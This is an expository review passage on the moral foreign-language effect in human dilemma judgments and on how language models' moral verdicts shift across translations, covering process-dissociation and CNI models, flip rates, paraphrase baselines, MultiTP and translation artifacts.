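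### More deliberation

Cipolletti, McFarlane and Weissglass (2016), in *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect*, argue that thinking in a foreign language activates systematic reasoning. Reading becomes harder, so people think more slowly, which leads them to give more weight to the number of lives at stake. On this view, people may be just as reluctant to harm the man but better at overriding their reluctance.

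If so, people should do better in a foreign language on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The students in the 2014 dilemma study did somewhat better on problems like this in their foreign language. But in another study that year, Costa and colleagues found no difference between the languages, and a later study that Hayakawa cites found none either.

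Hayakawa also describes a study by Geipel and colleagues that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People were more likely to answer "two", overlooking that the ark was Noah's, when the question was in a foreign language. They seem to have been reading less carefully.

A variant of the account attributes the extra control to switching languages. Participants usually speak their native language all day, so only those in the foreign-language group have to switch, and switching may put people in a more controlled frame of mind. Corey and colleagues made everyone switch by giving the two dilemmas in different languages. Of those who read the footbridge dilemma in English, 47% would push, compared with 29% of those who read it in Spanish. This 18-point gap was not significantly smaller than the 24-point gap in their experiment without switching.

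Even if a foreign language did make people deliberate more, this might not change their verdicts. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies that tried to make people think more or less carefully about sacrificial dilemmas, for instance by limiting their time or giving them a second task. These manipulations had no significant overall effect on people's choices.

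### Weaker access to norms

Geipel and colleagues proposed that a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to recall. Children learn many of these rules from adults who tell them what not to do. In one large collection of speech to children, 99% of the remarks about rules of conduct prohibited a particular action. People also remember things more easily in the language in which they formed the memory, so a dilemma in English may not remind an Italian of prohibitions learned in Italian.

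This would explain why language affects some dilemmas more than others without assuming that those dilemmas are more upsetting. Adults teach children not to push people and not to keep lost wallets, but there is no common rule against flipping switches, so a reader has to work out that flipping the switch in the dilemma amounts to killing someone.

Judgments of lies provide better evidence because they also test whether people are simply more lenient in a foreign language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments in which people found selfish lies more acceptable in a foreign language and polite white lies less acceptable. General leniency would have made both more acceptable. Weaker norms could explain both results, since norms condemn selfish lies and encourage white lies.

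The norm account fits studies of actual cheating less well. In one set of studies, people rolled a die in private and reported the result, and higher numbers earned them more money. If norms against cheating are weaker in a foreign language, people should have exaggerated more when using one. They exaggerated less, although another team later found no consistent difference.

A more direct approach is to tell people what the norm is. In *Language and Culture Interact in Moral Decision-Making*, Brieke, Wang and Harris (2024) showed Chinese speakers of English the supposed answers of previous participants to each dilemma, most of which were either utilitarian or deontological. People moved towards whichever majority they saw when the dilemmas were in English, but only towards a utilitarian majority when the dilemmas were in Chinese. Brieke and colleagues suggest that collectivist values may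 explain the result in Chinese.

The norm account would predict the English result if people who can't easily recall their own norms rely on the ones they are shown. But the result could also arise because most people already refuse to cause harm when they read in Chinese, which would leave a deontological majority little room to move them further. Following other people's answers also isn't the same as recalling a moral rule. Without native English speakers for comparison, the difference could come from Chinese and English themselves rather than from which of them is foreign.

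### Separating concern for outcomes from concern about harm

A person who would push the man may care a great deal about the five or very little about him. Process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these possibilities by presenting each dilemma in two versions. In the first version of one dilemma, a surgeon could end a coma patient's life support to save five people who need organs. In the second, the patient's death would only ease the effects of a long-term disease in five people. The benefits outweigh the harm in the first version, because one death saves five lives, but arguably not in the second.

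The method assumes that a person's answer comes about in one of three ways:

- With probability $U$, concern for outcomes decides. The person accepts the harm when it pays and rejects it when it does not.
- If outcomes do not decide, concern about doing harm does so with probability $D$. The person then rejects the harm in both versions.
- If neither concern decides, the person accepts the harm in both versions.

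The chances of rejecting the harm are therefore

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harm does not pay}) = U + (1-U)D,$$
$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harm pays}) = (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second line by $1-U$ gives $D$. If people reject 90% of harms that do not pay and 70% of harms that do, then $U = 0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$ and $D = 0.70/0.80 = 0.875$. The table compares these hypothetical native-language figures with three ways they might change:

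| | Native language | Foreign language, mostly $D$ falls | Foreign language, mostly $U$ falls | Native language, one answer in five a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject harm that does not pay | 90% | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| Reject harm that pays | 70% | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| $U$, concern for outcomes | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| $D$, concern about doing harm | 0.875 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Accept harm that pays (the usual measure) | 30% | 40% | 30% | 34% |

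In the second column of figures, utilitarian choices rise from 30% to 40% even though people care less about both outcomes and harm. In the third, both concerns fall but the usual measure stays the same, so an ordinary study would report that language made no difference. The last column shows that guessing also lowers both numbers, which is a weakness of the method.

In *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language* (2018), Muda, Niszczota and colleagues first applied process dissociation to the foreign-language effect, using Polish speakers who read in Polish or English. The usual measure showed no effect, but both $U$ and $D$ were lower in English. The researchers interpret this as less concern for everyone involved, both the many people to be saved and the few to be harmed.

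*Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments, also described in Hayakawa's dissertation, with almost 1,300 native speakers of German, English or Spanish. Each participant judged ten dilemmas in which causing harm led to the better outcome and ten in which it did not. $D$ was lower in the foreign language in all six experiments, by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. $U$ reliably fell in three experiments and did not reliably rise in any, with an average drop of 0.25. Hayakawa concludes that people using a foreign language feel less and do not think more.

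The part of that conclusion about thinking is better supported than the part about emotion. If deliberation caused the effect by making people care more about outcomes, $U$ should have risen, and it didn't. But a lower $D$ doesn't show that emotion is responsible, because $D$ would also fall if the rule against killing came to mind less easily. A more basic problem is that the usual measure showed no effect in these experiments, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, so they can't directly explain why people in other studies made more utilitarian choices. Hayakawa suggests that seeing dilemmas where harm leads to a better overall outcome alongside dilemmas where it doesn't may have changed how people answered.

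Kirova and colleagues used the same method with 237 Russian students and did find the usual effect. The students accepted 42% of the harms whose benefits outweighed them when the dilemmas were in Russian, and 50% when they were in English. $D$ was 0.35 standard deviations lower in English while $U$ was almost the same, so the rise in utilitarian choices in this sample came from weaker concern about harm.

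Students with lower scores on a standardized English test had a lower $U$ in English than in Russian, but those with higher scores did not. $D$ was lower in English regardless of score. Kirova and colleagues infer that reading in a foreign language takes up mental capacity that weaker readers need for weighing outcomes, and that something else lowers concern about harm even in good readers. The results also count against guessing, which should lower both $U$ and $D$, although the estimate of $U$ is too imprecise to rule out a small drop. Students who said they had understood the English dilemmas better had higher values of both $U$ and $D$.

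### Adding a preference for inaction

Process dissociation can't separate reluctance to cause harm from reluctance to intervene, so a foreign language might lower $D$ simply by making people more willing to act. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, separates the two by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. It estimates sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to moral norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$).

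In one set of dilemmas, you direct a hospital where a student has a contagious virus. In some versions, you decide whether to give her a medicine that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her, which a moral rule forbids. In others, you decide whether to take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, which a moral rule requires. The virus is either deadly to others or gives them stomach cramps, and this determines whether acting does more good than harm.

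| Action | Virus | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine | Deadly | $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ |
| Give the fatal medicine | Stomach cramps | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ |
| Take her out of quarantine | Stomach cramps | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ |
| Take her out of quarantine | Deadly | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ |

The formulas follow the same logic as before. The person chooses based on consequences with probability $C$. If they don't, they follow the moral rule with probability $N$. If they do neither, they do nothing with probability $I$ and act with probability $1-I$. Subtracting the second row from the first gives $C$, and subtracting the second from the fourth gives $(1-C)N$.

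Michał Białek and colleagues used this model in 2019 with Polish speakers who read the dilemmas in Polish or in one of four foreign languages. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf recount in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (2021) that the usual measure again showed no effect, but people were less sensitive to both consequences and norms in a foreign language. When Białek's team pooled their results with earlier ones, $C$, $N$, $U$ and $D$ were each 0.20 to 0.29 standard deviations lower in a foreign language.

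Nadarevic and colleagues then did not find this pattern in two preregistered studies of German speakers reading in German or English. In the first, 64 people judged 32 dilemmas each. Language had no overall effect on choices or on any of the three parameters. Fewer people would push the man in English (4%) than in German (17%). But with so few participants, the study had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting changes in $U$ or $D$ as small as those in earlier work.

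The second study was much larger, with 505 people who each judged four dilemmas. The usual measure again showed no overall effect. This time sensitivity to consequences ($C$) was higher in English, as the deliberation account would predict, whereas Białek and colleagues had found the opposite. But the model did not fit these data well, and the difference in $C$ had been in the other direction in the first study. Only a dilemma about torturing a kidnapper to find missing children showed the usual effect, and only barely. Nadarevic and colleagues conclude that the effect, if there is one, is small or fragile.

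They consider several reasons for the null results, including that English and German may be too similar and that judging many dilemmas in a row may dull people's reactions in any language. The second would explain why studies that use these models so often find no effect on choices, since the models require many answers from each person. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Kirova and colleagues found the effect with 20 dilemmas per person, while Nadarevic and colleagues found none with four.

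Readiness to act also did not differ between the languages in either of their studies. A model-based study by Mandy Hütter and a colleague reported such a difference, but only in personal dilemmas. The inaction parameter, $I$, is also the hardest of the three to measure. When people took the test twice, a month apart, their $I$ scores correlated at only 0.41, compared with more than 0.8 for $C$ and $N$.

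A drop in concern about harm is the most consistent result across these models, though the studies by Nadarevic and colleagues are a serious exception. The cause could be emotion, access to norms, or both together, since pushing the man is upsetting partly because it breaks a rule. To separate the two, researchers would need acts that are upsetting but break no familiar rule, or that break a rule without upsetting anyone. They would also need many more participants than the 72 who judged the wallet and baby dilemmas.

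### More rational, or less capable

Some researchers treat the foreign-language answer as the better one. Brouwer's *The interplay between emotion and modality in the Foreign-Language effect*, for example, defines the effect as an increase in "rational decisions". This view has some basis outside morality. People often choose differently when a doctor describes a treatment as having 70% survival instead of 30% mortality, although the two mean the same thing. This inconsistency shrinks in a foreign language, which is an improvement whatever one's values.

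*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* therefore concludes that a foreign language improves judgment when emotion misleads people, as with survival and mortality rates, and worsens it when good judgment depends on emotion and norms, as in judging crimes. The footbridge dilemma is hard to classify because philosophers disagree about the right answer, and calling the utilitarian choice rational assumes that utilitarians are right.

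Dilemmas in which the harm brings no greater benefit offer a fairer test, because utilitarians and deontologists agree that people should reject it. In Hayakawa's experiments, people accepted harm that brought a greater benefit about as often in either language, but $U$ was lower in the foreign one. Since $U$ is the difference between the rejection rates for the two kinds of dilemma, they must on average have accepted harm without a greater benefit more often in the foreign language, which is not better reasoning under either theory. The Russian students' results imply the same, because they accepted more harm that brought a greater benefit in English while $U$ stayed level.

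Dias Costa argues that people reasoning in a foreign language are less capable rather than more rational, because reading takes effort and they lack the words for complicated moral reasons. Saying that five is more than one is easy in a second language, but explaining why killing is worse than letting die is much harder, so people rely on the reason they can still express. As indirect support, Dias Costa cites a study in which groups that discussed dilemmas became more sensitive to consequences but no more sensitive to norms, perhaps because arguments about outcomes are easier to say aloud.

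One difficulty for this account is that most experiments ask only for a yes or no, so participants don't have to express any reasons. Dias Costa answers that people also find it harder to notice reasons they can't easily put into words. This is plausible but untested.

Dias Costa also uses an argument from Bialek and colleagues to explain how choices can become more utilitarian even when the reluctance to harm and the concern for saving lives both weaken. If both weaken by the same proportion, the stronger one loses more, and in the footbridge dilemma that is usually the reluctance to harm. Suppose the reluctance has a strength of 8 and the concern for the five people has a strength of 5. Cutting both by a quarter leaves 6 and 3.75, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.25.

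The reluctance to harm is still stronger, though, so the verdict changes only if something else, such as a passing mood, sways the now closer decision. The same process should also make people less willing to divert the trolley in the switch dilemma, where concern for the five is usually stronger. But in the 2014 experiment their willingness hardly changed. An equal weakening of both concerns therefore isn't enough to explain the results, and the reluctance to harm has to weaken more, as it did in the Russian students.

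Dias Costa proposes that researchers score the reasons people give as well as the choices they make. Dias Costa predicts that people who have to work harder to read a dilemma will give thinner reasons that mention duties, rights and promises less, even when they reach the same verdict. A distracting task should have a similar effect on people reasoning in their native language.

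## How much model verdicts differ between translations of the same dilemma

Most experiments compare different people in each language, because someone who has already judged the footbridge dilemma can't come to it fresh in a second language. A model can answer the same dilemma in a hundred languages, each in a separate conversation with no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore check whether the model's verdict on each dilemma changes with the language, as well as whether the overall share of each verdict changes.

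### Flip rate, net shift and the paraphrase baseline

Suppose a model answers ten sacrificial dilemmas in English and then in Chinese translation, where "yes" means accepting the harm:

| Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Chinese | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

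The model says yes to five dilemmas in each language. The net shift, which is the change in the overall rate of one verdict, is therefore zero. But the verdicts on dilemmas 4 to 7 have changed, so the flip rate, which is the share of dilemmas on which the verdict changes, is 40%. If $a$ of $n$ verdicts go from yes to no and $b$ go from no to yes, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{b-a}{n}.$$

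The net shift can't be larger than the flip rate, and the two are equal only if every flip goes in the same direction. This model looks consistent if you only check the net shift, but a user who asked about dilemma 4 would get opposite advice in the two languages. Real models show a similar gap. Between English and Chinese, Li and colleagues found maximum flip rates of 16% to 37%, depending on the model, but an average net shift between 1 and 11 points.

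Verdicts also flip when the language stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often this happens in English. They had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Running the same prompt again changed a model's verdict on 4% to 13% of the posts. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is hardly distinguishable from the effect of rerunning the prompt. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, even though the conflict stayed the same.

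A language shift is a difference in verdicts between languages that is larger than the difference between paraphrases within one language. If translating the dilemmas flips 20% of a model's verdicts and rewording them in English flips 18%, the model is sensitive to wording, and the change of language adds very little.

Whether verdicts differ more between translations than between paraphrases depends on what the paraphrases change. By van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures, a 20% flip rate between translations would be far above the rate for paraphrases that change only the weather, but below the rate for those that change the narrator. A translation replaces every word, so light edits probably set too low a baseline.

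Net shifts between languages also need to be checked against a rewording of the same questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how models answered the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, in different languages. When the language changed, GPT-3.5 moved 2.125 points along the economic axis with the official wording, but −0.031 points with a reworded questionnaire. The broader pattern of differences between languages persisted after the rewording, so language did matter, but one model's shift on one wording could be almost entirely due to phrasing. The questionnaire covers political opinions rather than moral dilemmas, but there is no obvious reason why verdicts on dilemmas would be unaffected by phrasing.

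Newer models may be steadier, at least when they reason before answering. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several ways the form of a yes-or-no question can bias a moral verdict. For Claude Opus 5, the largest of these biases was 0.32 with reasoning off and 0.02 with reasoning at maximum. GPT-5.5 had no bias above about 0.1 at any setting. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini is an exception, with a bias of 0.22 without reasoning and 0.32 with a little reasoning. These tests varied the form of the question rather than its language, but they mean a paraphrase baseline measured on an old model can't be used for a new one.

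### MultiTP: one set of dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a test called MultiTP for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024). They based it on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each vignette, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill one of two groups. The model has to say which group the car should save. The groups contain one to five characters, such as a girl, a doctor, a homeless person or a dog.

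Jin and colleagues wrote 460 vignettes in English, translated them into the other languages with Google Translate, and presented each vignette's two groups in both orders. Across 107 languages, this produced 98,440 prompts, which they gave to 19 models. Because models often decline to choose between lives, they used forced-choice wording. They also left out whether the car would have to swerve, because models tended to favor "swerving" over "keeping going".

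Each model's answers in a language reduce to six preferences. Each preference is the percentage of relevant cases in which the model saves a particular side:

| Choice between | Side counted | Llama 3.1 70B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and pets | Humans | 87% |
| Women and men | Women | 85% |
| More and fewer lives | More lives | 80% |
| Younger and older people | The younger | 76% |
| Fitter and less fit people | The fitter | 70% |
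| Higher and lower social status | Higher status | 66% |

To compare a model with people, Jin and colleagues write the percentages as fractions between 0 and 1 and take the straight-line distance between the model's six numbers and the human six:

$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left(p_{\text{model},i} - p_{\text{human},i}\right)^2}.$$

No single difference can exceed 1, so the score can't exceed $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. A gap of about 24.5 percentage points on every preference would give a score of 0.6. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest overall score, 0.55, and GPT-4o mini had the highest, 1.45.

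These scores penalize firm answers. A model that chose at random would have a preference of 0.5 on all six dimensions. It could never be more than 0.5 away from people on any of them, so its score could not exceed $\sqrt{6}/2 \approx 1.22$, whatever people prefer. A model can therefore get a low score even if it barely understood the question. GPT-4o mini's score was worse (higher) than 1.22 because it gave nearly the same answer every time. For example, it saved humans over pets in 100% of cases, while people were more divided.

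### What changed from language to language

Most models' preferences clearly varied with the language. Jin and colleagues measure this with a sensitivity score, which ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. Their formula takes the standard deviation of a model's preferences across languages, which is how far a typical language lies from the model's average. Their text, however, describes the score as the spread of misalignment scores.

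The formula does not make clear how the six preferences are combined into one number. If the squared deviations are summed, as in the misalignment score, a typical language would differ from the average by about 6 points on each preference for the most consistent model and about 10 points for the least consistent. If they are averaged, the typical difference would be 15 to 25 points, a much more serious inconsistency.

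Jin and colleagues also sorted the languages into four groups by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. In one group, which includes Hungarian and Kazakh, the model showed no preference between fit and unfit people. In another, which includes Georgian and Filipino, it saved pets more often than in the other three, where it always saved humans.

The result for the Georgian and Filipino group seems to reflect the model's poor handling of those languages more than a preference for animals. The group contains 24 of the languages, including Hausa, Hmong, Igbo and Somali, though also Dutch. If the 87% average for saving humans gives each language equal weight and the other groups are at or near 100%, this group must average about 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

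The groups don't match language families or regions in any obvious way. English, for example, is grouped with Finnish, Arabic, Korean and Chinese. Some of the sorting is probably noise. The language list accidentally includes Hebrew twice, under an old code and a new one, and GPT-3's results put the two entries in different groups, though Llama 3.1 70B's and GPT-4's put them in the same one.

Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment also varied by language, with scores of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Scores in less widely spoken languages covered about the same range, with 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.54 in Bosnian and 0.59 in Catalan. Across the 19 models, correlations between a language's misalignment score and its number of speakers ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. Jin and colleagues conclude that models are not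 noticeably less aligned in languages with fewer speakers.

That finding is narrower than it sounds. The number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text a model has seen in a language. Hindi, for example, has far more speakers than Dutch but a modest presence online. Guessing in a rare language also does little harm to this score and can even improve it. A model can also be equally misaligned in two languages but give opposite verdicts. If people save the young in 60% of cases, a model that does so 40% of the time in one language and 80% in another is equally far from them in both.

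### Whether the differences exceed the paraphrase baseline

Jin and colleagues tested paraphrases on a small scale. GPT-4 wrote five new versions of the vignettes' opening sentence, which describes the car and its brakes, and two models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, answered all five in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected if each answer were a coin toss.

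Rewording one sentence changed the verdict in about 19% of paraphrase pairs for these two models, considerably more than van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for small edits to Reddit posts. Swapping the order of the two groups had less effect, changing 13% of GPT-3's answers and at most 6% of any other model's.

A comparable flip rate between languages would show how much of the variation is due to language. But Jin and colleagues report the effect of language as a spread in preferences, and one can't be subtracted from the other. A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. If the vignettes are divided evenly, each preference rests on about 65 of them. If 19% of verdicts flip at random when the wording changes, two wordings will typically differ by

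$$\sqrt{0.19/65} \approx 0.054,$$

or 5.4 points on a preference, which puts each wording about 3.8 points from the average. The sensitivity scores of the two Llama 3 models are both close to 15, which means a typical deviation of either 6 or 15 points, depending on how the formula combines the preferences. With 15 points, wording noise would be a minor matter. With 6 points, it could account for more than a third of the variance. The calculation also assumes that the flips are independent, and a phrase that pushed many verdicts the same way would make the noise larger.

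MultiTP shows large differences in verdicts between translations of the same dilemma, but it tested paraphrases within a language for only 2 of its 19 models and 14 of its 107 languages. Those paraphrases also left the description of the two groups unchanged, whereas translation changes the whole text, so a full rewording might well change more verdicts.

MultiTP also has no footbridge case. Nobody pushes anyone, and the vignettes don't say what the car will do if left alone, so saving the larger group doesn't require intervening. Of the six preferences, saving more lives is the closest to a utilitarian choice, but most deontologists would also save more lives if the car had to hit someone. MultiTP therefore can't show whether models have anything like the human effect, which appears mainly in the footbridge case.

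### Other early studies

The models tested in MultiTP are now mainly of historical interest, since even the newest date from the summer of 2024. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree more closely with human preferences on the same kind of dilemma. This did not always hold in MultiTP, where the largest version of Gemma 2 scored 1.17, further from human preferences than the smallest at 0.96. MultiTP's general finding of weak agreement is still a starting point for newer work such as *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which looks for ways to bring a model closer to the preferences of a given country.

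Smaller studies from the same period also found differences between languages. In 2024, Karina Vida and colleagues gave five models Moral Machine scenarios in ten languages and found that a model's preferences varied with the language. According to Li and colleagues, Utkarsh Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that a model's ethical reasoning depends on the language of the prompt. Li and colleagues also cite Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues (2023) among those who argue that multilingual models may reflect the moral norms of English.

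Aditi Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used the Defining Issues Test, a psychological questionnaire about dilemmas. It scores how much weight someone gives to general moral principles, as opposed to self-interest or social convention, and does not score the verdict. GPT-4 scored about 56 in English and 49 in Chinese, according to figures collected in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

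### DeepSeek-R1 in English and Chinese

That newer model was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored 35 on the Defining Issues Test in English and 29 in Chinese. The six-point gap is about the same as GPT-4's, though both of DeepSeek-R1's scores are much lower. Without scores for reworded versions of the test, it is hard to say whether that is a large difference.

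Marjanović and colleagues also read the model's answers to moral dilemmas. In Chinese, the model tended to put professional duty above personal trust, and social norms above individual needs. In English, it tended to do the reverse. This is a qualitative judgment, and it seems to conflict with their observation that the model's reasoning put societal responsibility and professional duty above kindness and autonomy in both languages.

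In one example, the researchers asked whether a fictional country, Auroria, should share its clean-energy technology with a hostile neighbor. When asked in Chinese, the model explained China's position on climate cooperation before answering yes, even though the question never mentioned China.

The language also affected how much the model reasoned. On a set of questions about cultural values, it usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning in English and often none in Chinese. A different answer in Chinese could therefore result from the language itself or from the lack of reasoning. Claude Opus 5 showed a much larger bias with reasoning switched off, which suggests that the lack of reasoning is a serious possible cause.

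### More recent models

In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) gave five models 100 moral questions, such as whether you should always tell the truth, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The models answered yes, no or maybe with a short justification. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded an English translation of each response as 1, 3 or 5. Average grades were high, ranging from 4.49 for Llama 4 Scout to 4.99 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

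But these grades measure the quality of a response, including its justification, not whether the verdict is the same in each language. A model could say yes in Spanish and no in Hindi, justify both answers well and receive a 5 for each. The grades also depend on the grader. When Basu and colleagues had other models regrade a sample from all parts of their study, Qwen 3's grades were about 0.5 lower than Gemini's and GPT-5's were about 0.6 higher. Each difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst models.

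Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, found much larger differences. They asked models whether the answers to 4,750 questions on public issues expressed appropriate values, and compared the models' judgments with those of human annotators. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 26 points across 14 languages, and Claude Opus 4.6's by less than 12. Chen and colleagues collected the questions separately in each language instead of translating one set, so the Arabic questions may have been harder than the German ones. The 26-point difference is therefore not a language shift in the sense used here. Farid and colleagues did use translated dilemmas, and the 13 open models they tested, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, also gave different verdicts in different languages.

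For *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), Powdthavee had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rate how acceptable actions such as tax evasion, nepotism and whistleblowing were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each vignette appeared in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. For each vignette, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages. Among the 15 vignettes that left it unclear how well the institutions involved were working, the standard deviation ranged from 0.04, for a case of nepotism, to 0.34.

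Even at the top of that range, ratings in a typical language were only about a third of a point from the vignette's average. Differences this small are compatible with flip rates of 16% or more between just two languages, because a small change in a rating can turn a yes into a no if the model was close to undecided. Powdthavee's averages also combine all six models, so if Hindi made one model more permissive and another stricter by the same amount, the average would not change.

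## Translation artifacts and how to test for them

A translator can get every fact right, with five people on one track and one on the other, and still make the act sound worse or the person doing it less likeable. Researchers need to rule out such translation artifacts, or at least measure them, before they attribute a difference in verdicts to culture or to an AI analogue of the effect seen in humans.

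### Same facts, different dilemma

Translators constantly make choices that leave the facts alone but could affect a moral judgment:

| What can change | English | Possible translation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a verb | "push" him | Spanish *arrojar*, closer to "hurl" |
| Register | "a guy" | French *un individu*, which sounds like a police report |
| Politeness | "you" | German *du* (familiar) or *Sie* (formal) |
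| Gender | "a doctor" | Spanish *un médico* (masculine) or *una médica* (feminine) |
| Sense of the question | "permissible" | German *zulässig*, common in regulations, or *vertretbar*, "defensible" |

A translation that turns a doctor of unspecified gender into a man could by itself change whom Llama 3.1 70B saves, because the model usually saved women over men in MultiTP's vignettes.

An idiom in the translation can also change the dilemma. The writer of one Reddit post complains that a sister-in-law "lives at home" while her mother pays many of her bills. In the Chinese translation that Li and colleagues used, the sister-in-law "lies flat" in her mother's home, which is slang for giving up on work and ambition. A reader of the Chinese version has more reason to side with the writer.

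A single sentence can contain several such changes. For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish. One Reddit user had asked, "AITA for sleeping with her to break them up?" (AITA means "Am I the asshole?"). Claude translated "sleeping with her" as *przeleciałem ją*, roughly "I screwed her", instead of the neutral *przespałem się z nią*.

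The Polish verb is cruder, and it makes the woman the object of the act instead of a partner in it. Its ending also marks the writer as male, which the English sentence does not specify. The facts are otherwise the same, and the translation is grammatical. Claude chose this verb even though Skórski had instructed it to preserve the tone exactly. If a model then condemned the Polish writer more often than the English one, it might be responding to a nastier confession.

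Researchers need to translate the question they ask about a dilemma as well as the dilemma itself, unless they leave the question in English. Farid and colleagues wrote their prompts in the language of each test, so they needed 48 templates to cover eight sets of dilemmas in six languages.

### What the usual checks miss

Back-translation, the standard check in psychology, performs poorly in tests. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined the records of a large European survey on quality of life. When additional people compared the back-translations with the original questionnaire, they did not consistently flag the same problems. Behr also had native speakers check the translations directly, which showed that back-translation had caught some real problems but had also produced many false alarms and missed many other problems. Behr and Hanke (2019) warn particularly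 against relying on it alone.

Studies of language models often automate the comparison. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares each English scenario with its back-translation by counting shared words and scoring similarity of meaning. Both scores were high in almost every language, but the word overlap was noticeably lower for Zulu. These scores can miss changes in tone, because a program may translate the crude Polish verb back into "slept with", and both scores would then be high despite the cruder wording in Polish.

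The usual measure of similarity of meaning relies on embeddings. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. Skórski's translations averaged 0.89, above the 0.80 that researchers commonly take as a sign of equivalent meaning, and the crude confession is one of them.

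Low similarity scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues found that "frenemy" and the Chinese phrase "plastic sister" scored only 0.43, although both mean a friend who is really a rival. An embedding mostly reflects a text's topic, which is a poor guide to how bad the conduct in it sounds.

Skórski's other tests are more reassuring. Claude Sonnet graded about 2,000 of the translations and found no problems in 94.6%, although a Claude model had also produced them. Skórski also trained classifiers to recognize moral themes such as care and fairness. Given one Reddit post about care and one that was not, the care classifier ranked them correctly 85.0% of the time in English and 84.3% in Polish, so moral subject matter evidently survives translation. But a confession about sleeping with someone to break up a couple has the same themes however crude the verb is, so this test provides little evidence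 about whether translation preserves severity.

If only the 5% of translations graded as flawed could change a verdict, they would account for at most 5 percentage points of the flip rate, well below the rates Li and colleagues found between English and Chinese. Noticeable mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most flips, though changes in tone too slight for a grader to mention could cause more.

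Bilingual readers can judge tone directly. Farid and colleagues had native speakers compare several translation programs on a sample of dilemmas, and used the one that most often came closest to the original meaning. Two of the researchers in Li and colleagues' study, both native Chinese speakers fluent in English, read a random sample and agreed that the translations preserved the content and moral framing. Raters with no stake in the study would have been better. Bilingual raters also read one of the two versions in a foreign language, which may itself make wrongdoing seem milder. Including native speakers of each language would help expose that bias.

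To test whether a result depends on one translator's habits, researchers can have several translators translate the dilemma, ask the model about each version, and compare the verdicts. This is more useful than comparing the translations themselves. All the translators may still make the same mistake if the target language has no neutral word for something in the original.

The last option is to avoid translation by using dilemmas written separately in each language. Farid and colleagues used one such set, UniMoral, as a control and still found differences between languages. But the Hindi dilemmas may simply be harder than the English ones, and no one can compute a flip rate for dilemmas that have no counterpart in the other language. It is also unclear whether UniMoral avoids translation, because *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that translate English scenarios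 directly.

### Keeping the story fixed

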